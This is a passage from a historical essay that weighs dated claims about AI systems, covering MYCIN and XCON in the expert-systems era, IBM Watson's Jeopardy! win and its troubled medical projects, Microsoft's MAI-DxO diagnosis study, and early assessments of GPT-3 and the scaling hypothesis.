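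The test left out part of a physician's work, because somebody had already examined each patient and decided what to write in the summary. The results are therefore weak evidence of how MYCIN would have done with a hurried doctor at the keyboard. Yu and colleagues wrote that the program could be valuable to physicians with little experience of these infections, but left open whether physicians would accept it and how it would affect patients.

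### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

No hospital ever used MYCIN in routine care. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's builders explain that they could have tested it on patients with little extra work but expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons". Most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and saw no need for advice. To get advice from MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and answer a series of questions, many of them asking for laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. On a busy day, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour.

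MYCIN's backward reasoning made this worse because it put the program in control of the conversation. A doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait until the program prompted for it. The builders chose this design partly to avoid having the program process free English, which they thought would annoy doctors even more.

Two of the MYCIN team's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money for adding more rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in fixing the design in a new program. Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978. Over the next five years a new generation of antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's rules quickly went out of date.

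The same group then built ONCOCIN, which helped doctors follow experimental plans for cancer chemotherapy. Doctors in Stanford's cancer clinic used it on a limited scale from May 1981. They filled in an on-screen version of a form they had previously completed by hand. They could complete it in any order, and it took five to seven minutes. ONCOCIN's acceptance suggests that doctors had no general objection to advice from a program, but it doesn't count in MYCIN's favor because ONCOCIN was a successor.

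### XCON, the system that paid

The most celebrated commercial expert system, XCON, checked and completed orders for computers. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in parts, and a typical order had about 90 parts, including cabinets, cables and disk drives. Somebody had to check that the parts fitted together, add any that were missing, and draw a plan for the technicians. DEC had failed three times to automate this with ordinary programs. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then built a rule-based program called R1, which DEC used under the name XCON.

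The first version took four months to build and could handle only the simplest orders. McDermott spent four more months showing its results to DEC's specialists, who easily found mistakes, and fixing the rule behind each one. He reported in *R1* (1980) that the program had 772 rules by June 1980. Of these, 480 were about configuring computers, and the rest were general rules for using those 480.

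DEC tested the program in the fall of 1979 on 50 orders. Six experts spent one to two hours on each result and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. McDermott's team corrected the rules and ran the orders again, and all of them came out right. The second result is less impressive because the team had just fixed those errors, but 12 faults in 50 orders was already good enough for DEC to put the program to work.

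XCON still came close to cancellation three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the name "expert system", which led people at DEC to expect an instant expert, while the early version, R1, kept making mistakes. They compare R1 to a well-trained new employee, who also has a lot to learn. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON had about 3,500 rules and was configuring more than 97% of DEC's orders for the VAX-11 line.

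How much DEC saved with XCON is harder to establish. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a figure of $25 million a year. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* cites DEC's boast that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. Both figures could be right, since the larger one covers two systems, but DEC was proud of its program and may have exaggerated.

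By 1989 DEC also had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 a year each, a high guess for the time, they would have cost under $12 million a year, so the systems would still have paid for themselves if the savings were anywhere near what DEC reported. A company with fewer orders to check might never have recovered such a cost.

Much of the upkeep was unavoidable. About half of the 2,500 rules that DEC added to the original program dealt with new kinds of computer or new tasks, such as planning the layout of cables. The rules also affected one another. In the 1980 version, a rule could come directly after about three others and lead to about three more, so a change in one place could cause trouble elsewhere. Upkeep stayed expensive and DEC needed a costly rewrite, even though anyone could in principle add a rule without touching the rest of the program.

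### What people claimed during the boom

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind much of this work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a highly capable professional. In May 1983 Frederick Hayes-Roth, of the new company Teknowledge, told a business workshop that expert systems "equal or even exceed" human experts in complex tasks. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduces the passage. Both men had a financial interest, since Feigenbaum had co-founded three companies and Hayes-Roth was selling expert systems.

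MYCIN and XCON gave both men's claims some support. MYCIN matched specialists on one decision, and XCON did well in its first formal test with fewer than 800 rules. Neither result showed that the method would work for complex tasks in general, so both men were claiming that success on specific tasks would carry over to others. XCON's later growth suggests that a few hundred rules may be enough to do a fixed task well, but not to keep doing it well when the task changes.

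The Computer Museum (1985) told visitors to an exhibit that industry was using several hundred expert systems, for everything from canning soup to planning space missions. Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, listed about sixty that were in routine use or field tests. He had helped to build MYCIN and had no reason to understate the number, though he may have missed systems that companies kept secret. Industry probably didn't have several hundred in use until several years after the exhibit.

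In 1985 a conference on AI in Los Angeles drew more than 7,500 people, and Gaines recalls that it felt like a rock concert. He also reprints a market projection from that year that sales of AI products would grow from about $0.7 billion in 1985 to $4.2 billion in 1990. Expert systems made up only $810 million of the 1990 figure, while the largest item was special AI computers, at nearly $1.6 billion.

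### What the doubters said

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on whether expectations had risen too high, held at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott, who built R1. Drew McDermott described a worst case that some people were already calling the "AI Winter". In this scenario, within five years the Pentagon's program for self-driving vehicles would collapse, the startups would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said he didn't think this, or even a milder version, was very likely.

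Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He predicted that the groups would produce less than their bosses expected and that the bosses would turn against AI, even if the work was just taking longer than planned. Ron Ohlander, who represented the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue.

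John McDermott disagreed with the premise. He thought people with false expectations would learn what the technology could and couldn't do, and would be glad of whatever help it gave them. Someone in the audience then asked for successful systems other than R1, and said, "I don't see any." McDermott named several, but admitted he didn't know how much their owners used the ones outside DEC.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a more basic objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules but experts recognize situations, so a rule-based program could become competent but never expert. MYCIN's ratings are evidence against that conclusion, at least for choosing drugs from a written summary. But the brothers may have been right about people. If experts followed rules they could recite, knowledge engineers would have had little need to watch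 them work.

Bobrow and colleagues, who built such systems themselves, set narrower limits. They thought a suitable task would take an expert an hour or two. Simpler software could probably handle shorter tasks, and much longer ones were likely to need too much knowledge. They warned against tasks that depend on common sense, on understanding English, or on guessing what people intend. They advised automating work that is "fairly routine and mundane", which describes XCON well but is far more modest than what Hayes-Roth had told the business workshop.

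### What became of the systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up the first wave of commercial systems. He used a telephone survey to trace many of the applications in a 1987 catalog and recorded what had happened to each by 1992. About a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

Gill found that technical performance and cost were not the main reasons expert systems fell out of use, though poor performance is the usual explanation. Users had not accepted some systems. In other cases the developers had left, the company had struggled to move from building the system to maintaining it, or the company's priorities had changed. MYCIN was not a commercial product, but it had nearly all of these problems.

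An expert system could become unnecessary before it was finished. Bobrow and colleagues describe one that Xerox was building to diagnose faults in a computer disk unit. Repairs to the unit took up between 30% and 50% of the repair group's resources. After three months' work, the project paused for another three. By the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one with a single, easily swapped circuit board and no longer needed the program.

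Gill's finding is good evidence against the common verdict, but a catalog of commercial applications leaves out most of the many projects that never produced anything worth listing. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988) wrote in *Expert systems* that too many projects still ended without a working system of any value. Their admission carries some weight because they worked for the research firm Ovum and were optimistic about the field. Technical failure may well have been common before projects reached the catalog, where Gill's survey would not have found it.

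Technical and managerial causes are also hard to separate. Losing a developer is a management problem, but it does far more damage when the program needs constant changes and few people know how to make them. Companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed new experts to maintain it. The finished systems often worked, but the method made them unusually dependent on the people who built them. It is harder to say whether a survival rate of one in three is bad, because that would require a similar count for ordinary business software of the period.

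Meanwhile, the number of systems in use was rising. In 1988 Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 banks that were leaders in the field and found working expert systems at 19 of them. Of the 12 they studied closely, at least seven had gone into use within the previous year. One French bank had cut the time for deciding on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* later found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or after. The museum's figure of "several hundred" had probably come true by then.

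### What became of the market

The companies that sold expert systems did much worse than the systems themselves. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) was still telling senior managers that expert systems were an opportunity for business "now". A year later, Johnson and colleagues described 1987 and 1988 as a terrible period when the four best-known American startups all lost money and cut staff. The specialized computers, the largest part of the 1985 projection, lost their market to cheaper, ordinary machines.

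Gill reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. The gap was probably narrower for expert systems alone. The 1985 projection put their sales at $570 million in 1989. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimates that American firms selling tools for building expert systems took in $104.7 million that year, including consulting. That figure leaves out hardware, ready-made applications and the consulting work of general software firms. The newsletter notes that Ovum's estimates were about twice as high, which is still well under half of the forecast.

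One-year forecasts were also wrong. The newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, had expected vendors to sell 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but they sold about 237. He nevertheless announced in early 1990 that "the AI winter is over" and that the next two years would be even better.

According to an account in Communications of the ACM, the real AI winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money elsewhere. Drew McDermott's worst case, which included the failure of every startup and the renaming of AI work, came close to happening on schedule. Not every startup failed, and Teknowledge still had about 50 employees in 2000. But in 1984 an audience member at the panel, who was from one of America's 50 largest companies, said his group was already avoiding the terms "AI" and "expert systems",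 and by 1988 some vendors were doing the same.

Johnson and colleagues predicted in 1988 that expert systems would "creep gradually" into ordinary data processing. That prediction held up much better than their forecast of a distinct industry growing by more than 30% a year. Gaines describes how the rules survived in business software under other names, such as "business rules", and treats this as a case of the AI effect. At the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system that staff called "Phil in a box" took over monitoring fermentation tanks from a specialist named Phil, which saved him 40 hours a month. Phil retired in 1993, and in 2000 Lilly's engineers were still writing about the system as a success.

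### Dated claims and verdicts

| Date | Claim | Concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | MYCIN compares favorably with specialists in choosing drugs for meningitis (Yu and colleagues) | Performance | Held, on ten cases |
| 1980 | R1 is a highly competent configurer of VAX-11/780 computers (McDermott) | Performance | Held |
| 1983 | Expert systems equal or exceed human experts in complex tasks (Hayes-Roth) | Performance | Partly held, for some narrow tasks |
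| Early 1980s | A few hundred rules can match a professional (Feigenbaum) | Performance | Partly held, for fixed and narrow tasks |
| 1986 | Expert systems need continual extension and change (Bobrow and colleagues) | Upkeep | Held |
| 1985 | Industry uses several hundred expert systems (The Computer Museum) | Adoption | Still open; probably too early |
| 1984 | Disappointed customers will learn the limits and keep their support (John McDermott) | Adoption and funding | Partly held; users became more realistic, but many backers left |
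| 1984 | An AI winter is not very likely (Drew McDermott) | Funding | Failed |
| 1985 | The AI market will reach $4.2 billion in 1990 (projection in Gaines) | Market size | Failed, by about a factor of ten |

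## What did Watson's Jeopardy! win show, and why did it not carry over to medicine?

An expert system could use only the knowledge that people had written into its rules. Watson drew its answers from encyclopedias, news articles, literary works and other text written for people, so IBM didn't need to interview a specialist on every subject a quiz might cover. This was much of its appeal to doctors, because the medical literature was growing faster than anyone could read it.

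### How Watson chose an answer

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue phrased as a statement and reply with a question. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains part of Watson using the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which the right reply is "Who is Nixon?"

Watson first analyzed the clue to determine what type of answer it called for. It then ran several searches through its stored text, with no internet connection during play, and pulled several hundred names and phrases from the results as candidate answers. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Watson could not answer the rest correctly, because every later step only chose among the candidates.

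A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson then searched again for passages that mentioned each one, and more than 50 programs scored the evidence. For the pardon clue, one passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another compared the grammar of the clue and the passage, and scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. When a clue mentioned a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and keep Cervantes.

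Finally, a statistical model combined each candidate's scores into a confidence figure. The team had trained this model on old clues with known answers, so that it learned how much weight to give each score. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate was above a threshold.

The threshold mattered because a wrong answer costs money. Ferrucci and colleagues imagine a system that can answer 40 clues out of 100. If it answers all 100, it is right 40% of the time. If it knows exactly which of its answers are right and tries only the 50 clues it is most confident about, it gets 40 of those 50, or 80%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, it averages 40% however few clues it tries.

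By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right, up from 70% right at the end of 2008. At that point, answering a single clue took two hours on one processor. Spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores cut that to three to five seconds. Two older question-answering systems, which the team had tried with little adaptation, got fewer than 15% of clues right.

The team also analyzed nearly 2,000 past games. During his record run of 74 wins, Ken Jennings answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right. That comes to about 57 correct answers per 100 clues, compared with about 60 for Watson. But Jennings could answer only when he beat two opponents to the buzzer, whereas Watson had no opponents in these tests. So in 2010, Jennings probably still knew more of the answers than Watson did.

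### The match

Ferrucci (2013) recalls sitting in the audience at IBM's research laboratory on January 14, 2011, with executives and major clients, as Watson beat Jennings and Brad Rutter. The public saw the result a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, according to *Weighing Watson's Impact* in Communications of the ACM. Jennings wrote a joke under his last answer: "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords."

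IBM and the show's producers had agreed to exclude clues with pictures or sound and categories that the host has to explain. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that a few games could not give statistically meaningful results for question answering, partly because large bets can decide a game. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues were better evidence of what Watson could do, though far fewer people heard about them.

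Watson made its "Toronto" error in the final round, in which every contestant has to answer. In an ordinary round it could stay silent when its confidence was below the threshold, but here it had to give its best candidate, and it displayed "Toronto" with a row of question marks. The answer was wrong, but the confidence estimate had worked. A person would have ruled out Toronto because the category was "U.S. Cities", but *Jeopardy!* category titles are often puns, and Ferrucci and colleagues noted that some are misleading for a computer. Anyone thinking of using Watson in a hospital still had reason to worry, because the error showed that a program with a high average score could make mistakes no competent person would make.

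People argued longer about the buzzer. Contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for half a second, as Ferrucci and colleagues explain, so human champions try to anticipate the light. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and pressed its button with a mechanical device, so if it had an answer ready, it was almost never early or late. Jennings and others thought this was a large advantage.

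They were probably right. On a clue that all three contestants could answer, timing decided who got the money. But buzzing quickly only helped if the answer was correct, so Watson's score still reflects real ability at answering questions. The match showed that Watson could beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!*, but not that it knew more than they did.

### What people said in 2011

Ten years into the century, Richard Doherty, an analyst at the technology consultancy Envisioneering, told the Associated Press that Watson was the "most significant breakthrough of this century". The claim now looks badly wrong, since later systems such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT owe little to Watson's collection of scoring programs.

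Lillian Lee, who studied language processing at Cornell University, was also enthusiastic but more precise. She called Watson "an absolutely extraordinary achievement" and said the contest had shown a machine answering questions on a broad range of subjects in real time. She also defended it against people who had dismissed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as brute force. Her assessment has held up because it was limited to what Watson had done.

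Searle's argument that Watson didn't know it had won was about understanding, and it has no bearing on whether Watson would be useful to a doctor. MYCIN could pick the right antibiotic without knowing anything in Searle's sense. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, doubted the approach instead. "Even if Watson were scaled up, it wouldn't be humanlike in its intelligence," she told Keany (2011), in *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy!*. Nobody built the larger Watson needed to test this.

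David Ferrucci, who led the team, called Watson a breakthrough in how to combine many methods in one system. He said in 2011 that "we have only scratched the surface" of language understanding. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that he also warned IBM colleagues that Watson was built for a trivia game and might well fail a second-grade reading test. That account appeared ten years later, so it doesn't count as a first impression, but it fits what he said publicly at the time.

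In an advertisement the day after the broadcast, IBM said it was already exploring uses for Watson's skills in "health care, finance, law and academia." That was a cautious claim, and it was true. IBM's announcement with Nuance the same day went further and described a doctor using Watson to settle confidently on a diagnosis.

Watson's scientists, as well as its marketers, were optimistic about using it beyond Jeopardy! In 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that they were already adapting Watson's design to medicine, and that their results "strongly suggest" it could serve as a foundation for question answering in general.

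### From the quiz to the clinic

They had some evidence for this. In 2008 the team tried the system on questions from TREC, a long-running evaluation for search and question-answering software. Without changes, it got about 35% right, though it was scoring above 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues. The team then spent a few weeks adding components for TREC questions and retraining the model that weighs the scores, and accuracy rose above 60%. The older systems, designed with TREC in mind, scored below 50%.

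So the design did transfer, but only after the team had practiced on the new task, which was also a set of short questions with known answers. The 35% result deserved more attention than it got, because it showed that Watson's skill at one quiz did not fully carry over even to an easier one.

The health insurer WellPoint hired Watson in September 2011 to help doctors make diagnoses and suggest treatments. By about 2012, the Cleveland Clinic, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston were working with IBM on their own versions. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reports that by June 2015 they had found that the version that won Jeopardy! was of no real use in medicine. A patient might want to hand over hundreds of pages of records and ask what was wrong, but IBM engineer Mike Barborak said this "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer."

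Each hospital therefore had to train its own version. Doctors and programmers chose reference texts, entered cases and asked thousands of questions, and researchers adjusted the algorithms by hand when the answers were poor. Watson's great advantage had been its ability to learn from text, but Memorial Sloan Kettering's lung cancer specialists often made decisions that no journal article or guideline could have supplied, so the developers had to learn by watching them practice. Knowledge engineers had done similar work to build expert systems.

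The cancer specialists at the University of North Carolina had seen Watson on Jeopardy! and assumed it was an answer machine, while IBM's staff struggled with gaps in the hospital's genetic data. "We talked past each other for about a year," Norman Sharpless, who had run the cancer center, told Lohr. Eventually they found that Watson was suited to searching thousands of research papers for mentions of gene mutations and matching them to a patient's mutations, which sometimes pointed to treatments the doctors might have missed. IBM dropped the resulting product at the end of 2020. By then it had also shelved Watson for Oncology, the treatment adviser it had developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering.

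MD Anderson's project was the most ambitious. The hospital wanted a bedside tool that would read a patient's records and the cancer literature and recommend treatment. Watson had trouble with doctors' notes and patient histories. Then the hospital switched to a new electronic record system, and Watson couldn't access the patient data. MD Anderson gave up on the project in 2016 after four years and $62 million.

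That sum comes from a public audit by the University of Texas. The auditors examined how the hospital had bought and paid for the system and gave no opinion on whether it worked, so the audit is good evidence of the cost but little evidence of the quality of Watson's advice. The evidence for the technical problems is mostly what people involved told reporters afterward.

In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that doctors outside the United States had complained that Watson for Oncology's advice reflected American practice. In 2018 it reported on internal IBM documents that described some of the program's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM had little reason to invent such criticism of its own product, so the problem was almost certainly real, though the documents don't show how common it was in use.

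IBM had spent more than $4 billion on companies with medical data. In 2022 it sold most of Watson Health's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM kept the Watson name on a range of business software, for which it counted 40,000 customers in 2021. One was the insurer WellPoint, by then called Anthem, which was using Watson Assistant to answer customers' inquiries ten years after adopting Watson to help with diagnosis.

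### Why agreement with doctors is a weak test

Most published evidence on Watson for Oncology concerns concordance, the share of cases in which the program's advice matches that of a panel of human specialists. The program sorted treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Researchers usually counted a match if the panel's choice fell into either of the first two groups. Agreement varied widely by country and type of cancer.

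High concordance doesn't show how often a program is right. In a hypothetical example, a panel chooses the best treatment for 90 of 100 patients, and a program agrees with the panel on 90 of the 100, so concordance is 90%. If the ten disagreements were the ten cases the panel got wrong, and the program got them all right, it would be right for all 100 patients. If the program instead repeated the panel's ten mistakes and added ten of its own, it would be right for only 80.

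A program that always agrees with doctors also can't improve their decisions, though it might reassure them. Yet in a concordance study, every disagreement lowers the program's score. To find out whether the program or the doctors were right, researchers have to look at what happened to patients, ideally after assigning some doctors to use the program and others to work without it.

Differences in local practice could also explain the variation between countries. Specialists at one New York hospital trained Watson for Oncology. Doctors elsewhere follow other guidelines, and their patients may not be able to get or afford the same drugs. Low concordance might therefore mean that the advice was bad, or that it was good in New York but impractical at the hospital that tested it. Concordance might also be high only because most patients in the study had a cancer with one standard treatment.

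### What the quiz had supplied

Watson's builders had relied on a huge supply of questions with known answers. They were able to run more than 5,500 experiments in three years because a computer could check every result against those answers. Cancer care has no comparable set of correct answers. Hospital records show which treatment a patient received and perhaps how long the patient lived, but not what would have happened with a different drug. Even that partial feedback can take years to arrive.

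A quiz clue also contains everything a contestant needs, in a sentence or two that a professional writer has checked. Medical records were often full of errors, and hospitals had designed them more for administration than for care. IEEE Spectrum reports that a separate project at the Cleveland Clinic was trying to make them usable by both doctors and Watson, but Neil Mehta, the physician in charge, said it had not yet succeeded.

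Quiz answers, such as the date of Nixon's pardon, also rarely change. In medicine, a new drug can make last year's best cancer treatment the wrong choice, and then somebody has to retrain the program. New antibiotics had made MYCIN's rules outdated in much the same way.

Watson's confidence threshold could have been useful in a clinic, because a program that withholds low-confidence answers is safer than one that always offers advice. But the threshold was only as reliable as the confidence scores, which came from training on questions with known answers.

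### Was Watson only too early?

Manoj Saxena, who once ran the Watson business, told Lohr that the original goal was laudable but not realistic. Shane Greenstein, who co-wrote a Harvard Business School case study of the MD Anderson project, said the hospital had aimed as high as possible "with an immature technology." In 2015 IEEE Spectrum blamed impatience, compared medical AI to the personal computer in the 1970s, and predicted it would take years to mature.

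A newer system partly tests this defense. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in a post titled *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system uses a different technology from Watson, directing a large language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks the others' work for consistency.

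*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a test built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or a program sees only a short opening summary, such as one about a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the doctor or program requests. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

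Microsoft's researchers checked the models that stood in for people. Physicians reviewed 508 replies from the model with the case file, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model acting as judge on five.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

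The size of the lead depends a good deal on the comparison. MAI-DxO did nearly four times as well as physicians without references, 2.3 times as well as physicians with them, and 1.7 times as well on the more typical cases. The physicians worked alone and none were specialists, although in practice specialists or teams would usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal.

Even so, this is much better evidence for computer diagnosis than there ever was for Watson. Nori and colleagues also tested o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with only a few lines of instructions, and it got 78.6% of the journal cases right. A cost-conscious version of MAI-DxO using o3 scored 79.9% and cut the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397. The simulated panel mostly saved money, while most of the accuracy came from a model that OpenAI had not built for medicine. IBM had needed a new version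 of Watson for each hospital and task.

But the simulation leaves out many of the things that stopped Watson. Every case has a known answer. Doctors at a leading hospital have already examined the patient, selected the findings that matter and written them up clearly. The record system does not change partway through. The emergency cases are a step closer to ordinary practice, since they appear to be the set that *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes as coming from anonymized hospital records. Even there, a model supplies the facts on request. In these respects the *Science* study is more like the *Jeopardy!* match than MD Anderson's project.

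The defense is therefore right that it was reasonable to think computers would one day help with diagnosis, since a computer can now do well, at least on paper, at the diagnostic reasoning IBM described in 2011. But more time would probably not have got Watson to that point. The progress came from large language models, which replaced Watson's design, so MAI-DxO's results don't count in Watson's favor, just as ONCOCIN's don't count in MYCIN's.

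Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will have patients talk to MAI-DxO and compare its assessments with physicians'. This will test the program on people who forget things and describe their symptoms badly. But if the researchers only measure how often the program and the physicians agree, it will be another concordance study. They will need to follow the patients long enough to learn which assessments were correct.

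### Dated claims and verdicts

| Date | Claim | Concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Watson's design can serve as a foundation for question answering in general (Ferrucci and colleagues) | Transfer | Partly held; it adapted to TREC but struggled in cancer care |
| 2011 | Watson is the most significant breakthrough of the century (Doherty) | Importance | Failed |
| 2011 | Watson is an extraordinary achievement in real-time question answering (Lee) | Performance | Held |
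| 2011 | Watson has only scratched the surface of language understanding (Ferrucci) | Limits | Held |
| February 2011 | Watson does not know it won (Searle) | Understanding | Still open |
| February 2011 | Doctors could use Watson to settle confidently on a diagnosis (IBM) | Transfer | Failed |
| February 2011 | The work with Nuance will yield products in 18 to 24 months (IBM) | Adoption | Partly held at most |
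| December 2011 | A scaled-up Watson would not be humanlike in its intelligence (Mitchell) | Approach | Still open; nobody built one |
| June 2015 | AI in health care will take years to mature (IEEE Spectrum) | Adoption | Held |
| October 2026 | MAI-DxO is a step toward medical superintelligence (Microsoft AI) | Transfer | Still open; no results from patients yet |

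## What did the first users and critics of GPT-3 get right and wrong?

IBM had to train a new version of Watson for each hospital that wanted one. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, seemed to need no retraining, because a user could give it a new task by typing a few examples.

### What was new in May 2020

GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had also learned to predict text. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, but OpenAI had hardly changed the design.

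Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of the job and so changed its parameters. With GPT-3, users could put the examples in the prompt instead, which OpenAI called few-shot learning. A pseudonymous blogger who worked in machine learning, nostalgebraist (2020), illustrated this with capital cities. The user types three questions about the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, each followed by the right answer, and then asks about Brazil. The most likely continuation is Brasília. The parameters stay the same, so the next user can have the same model translate a letter.

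### "A disappointing paper"

nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 but titled the post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. It dates from late May 2020, just after OpenAI's paper came out and before most people could try the model. Its main complaint was that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown how much a language model gains from size when few people knew this, and by 2020 everyone in the field did.

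nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 was learning anything from the examples in a prompt. In one of OpenAI's graphs, the first example raised the scores and further examples added very little. The arithmetic tests used 50 worked sums, and nostalgebraist couldn't see what the fiftieth told the model that the first 49 had not. If GPT-3 had learned to add during training, it shouldn't need 50 reminders of what a plus sign means. If it was working out the rules from the examples, it should also be able to learn an invented arithmetic in which the plus sign means something else. nostalgebraist proposed this as a test in the discussion under the post.

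This was a good question, because the examples had more than doubled GPT-3's score on three-digit addition. One reader took such jumps as proof that GPT-3 could reason about any pattern. A more modest explanation is that the examples indicated what kind of text to produce, and GPT-3 then used what it had already learned. The scores fit both explanations, but a test with invented arithmetic rules could tell them apart.

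nostalgebraist was more impressed by a small test that OpenAI had treated as a sideshow. The prompt explained that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". OpenAI reported six successes in six such tries, while it had measured about 40 duller tasks in detail.

In the discussion, nostalgebraist also predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting for practical work. In nostalgebraist's experience, spending a few days preparing examples of the exact problem produced better results than any method that didn't use such examples.

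### The summer of demonstrations

In June 2020 OpenAI was letting selected people, including the writer Gwern, send prompts to GPT-3 over the internet. Gwern (2020), in *GPT-3*, reported that the model wrote better poems than a version of GPT-2 that Gwern had fine-tuned on poetry, and that it could produce puns, science fiction and literary parodies. Gwern called the results "creative, witty, deep".

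These trials brought GPT-3 more attention. Gwern had complained that researchers paid almost no attention to the May announcement. By mid-July people were trading examples on Twitter and forums, as in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), and by August 22 hundreds of media outlets had written about GPT-3. Most readers saw only the examples users had chosen to share, so they found it hard to tell how often GPT-3 failed.

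Users also found that small changes to a prompt could greatly affect GPT-3's output. The July blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) tried four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each. It warned that this sensitivity made it hard to know what the model could do, because failure at a task "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

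### The scaling argument

Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, made the strongest case for GPT-3's importance. The essay starts from a regularity that OpenAI's researchers had measured. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When researchers use more computing power, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law:

loss = a × (computing power)^(−b)

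Suppose b is 0.05 (an invented figure). Ten times the computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, so the loss keeps falling, but each cut takes more computing power than the last.

Gwern had expected the curve to flatten at around 100 billion parameters, but it had not flattened at GPT-3's 175 billion. Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and worth building. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train and that the larger models might cost between $10 million and $100 million, which is little for a government or a large company. Gwern also saw support for the more radical scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence is just simple neural networks trained at a large enough scale on varied enough experience.

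Predicting abilities from loss is the weak point, because a smooth fall in the loss doesn't show which tasks a larger model will be able to do. Readers of nostalgebraist's post argued about this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, scores had stayed flat between models of 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, then jumped at 175 billion. A reader called dxu listed eight tasks with jumps of this kind and argued that tasks on which GPT-3 was still poor might jump later. nostalgebraist thought the jumps were random variation, because each point on the graphs rested on too little data. Nobody could settle this without testing a bigger model.

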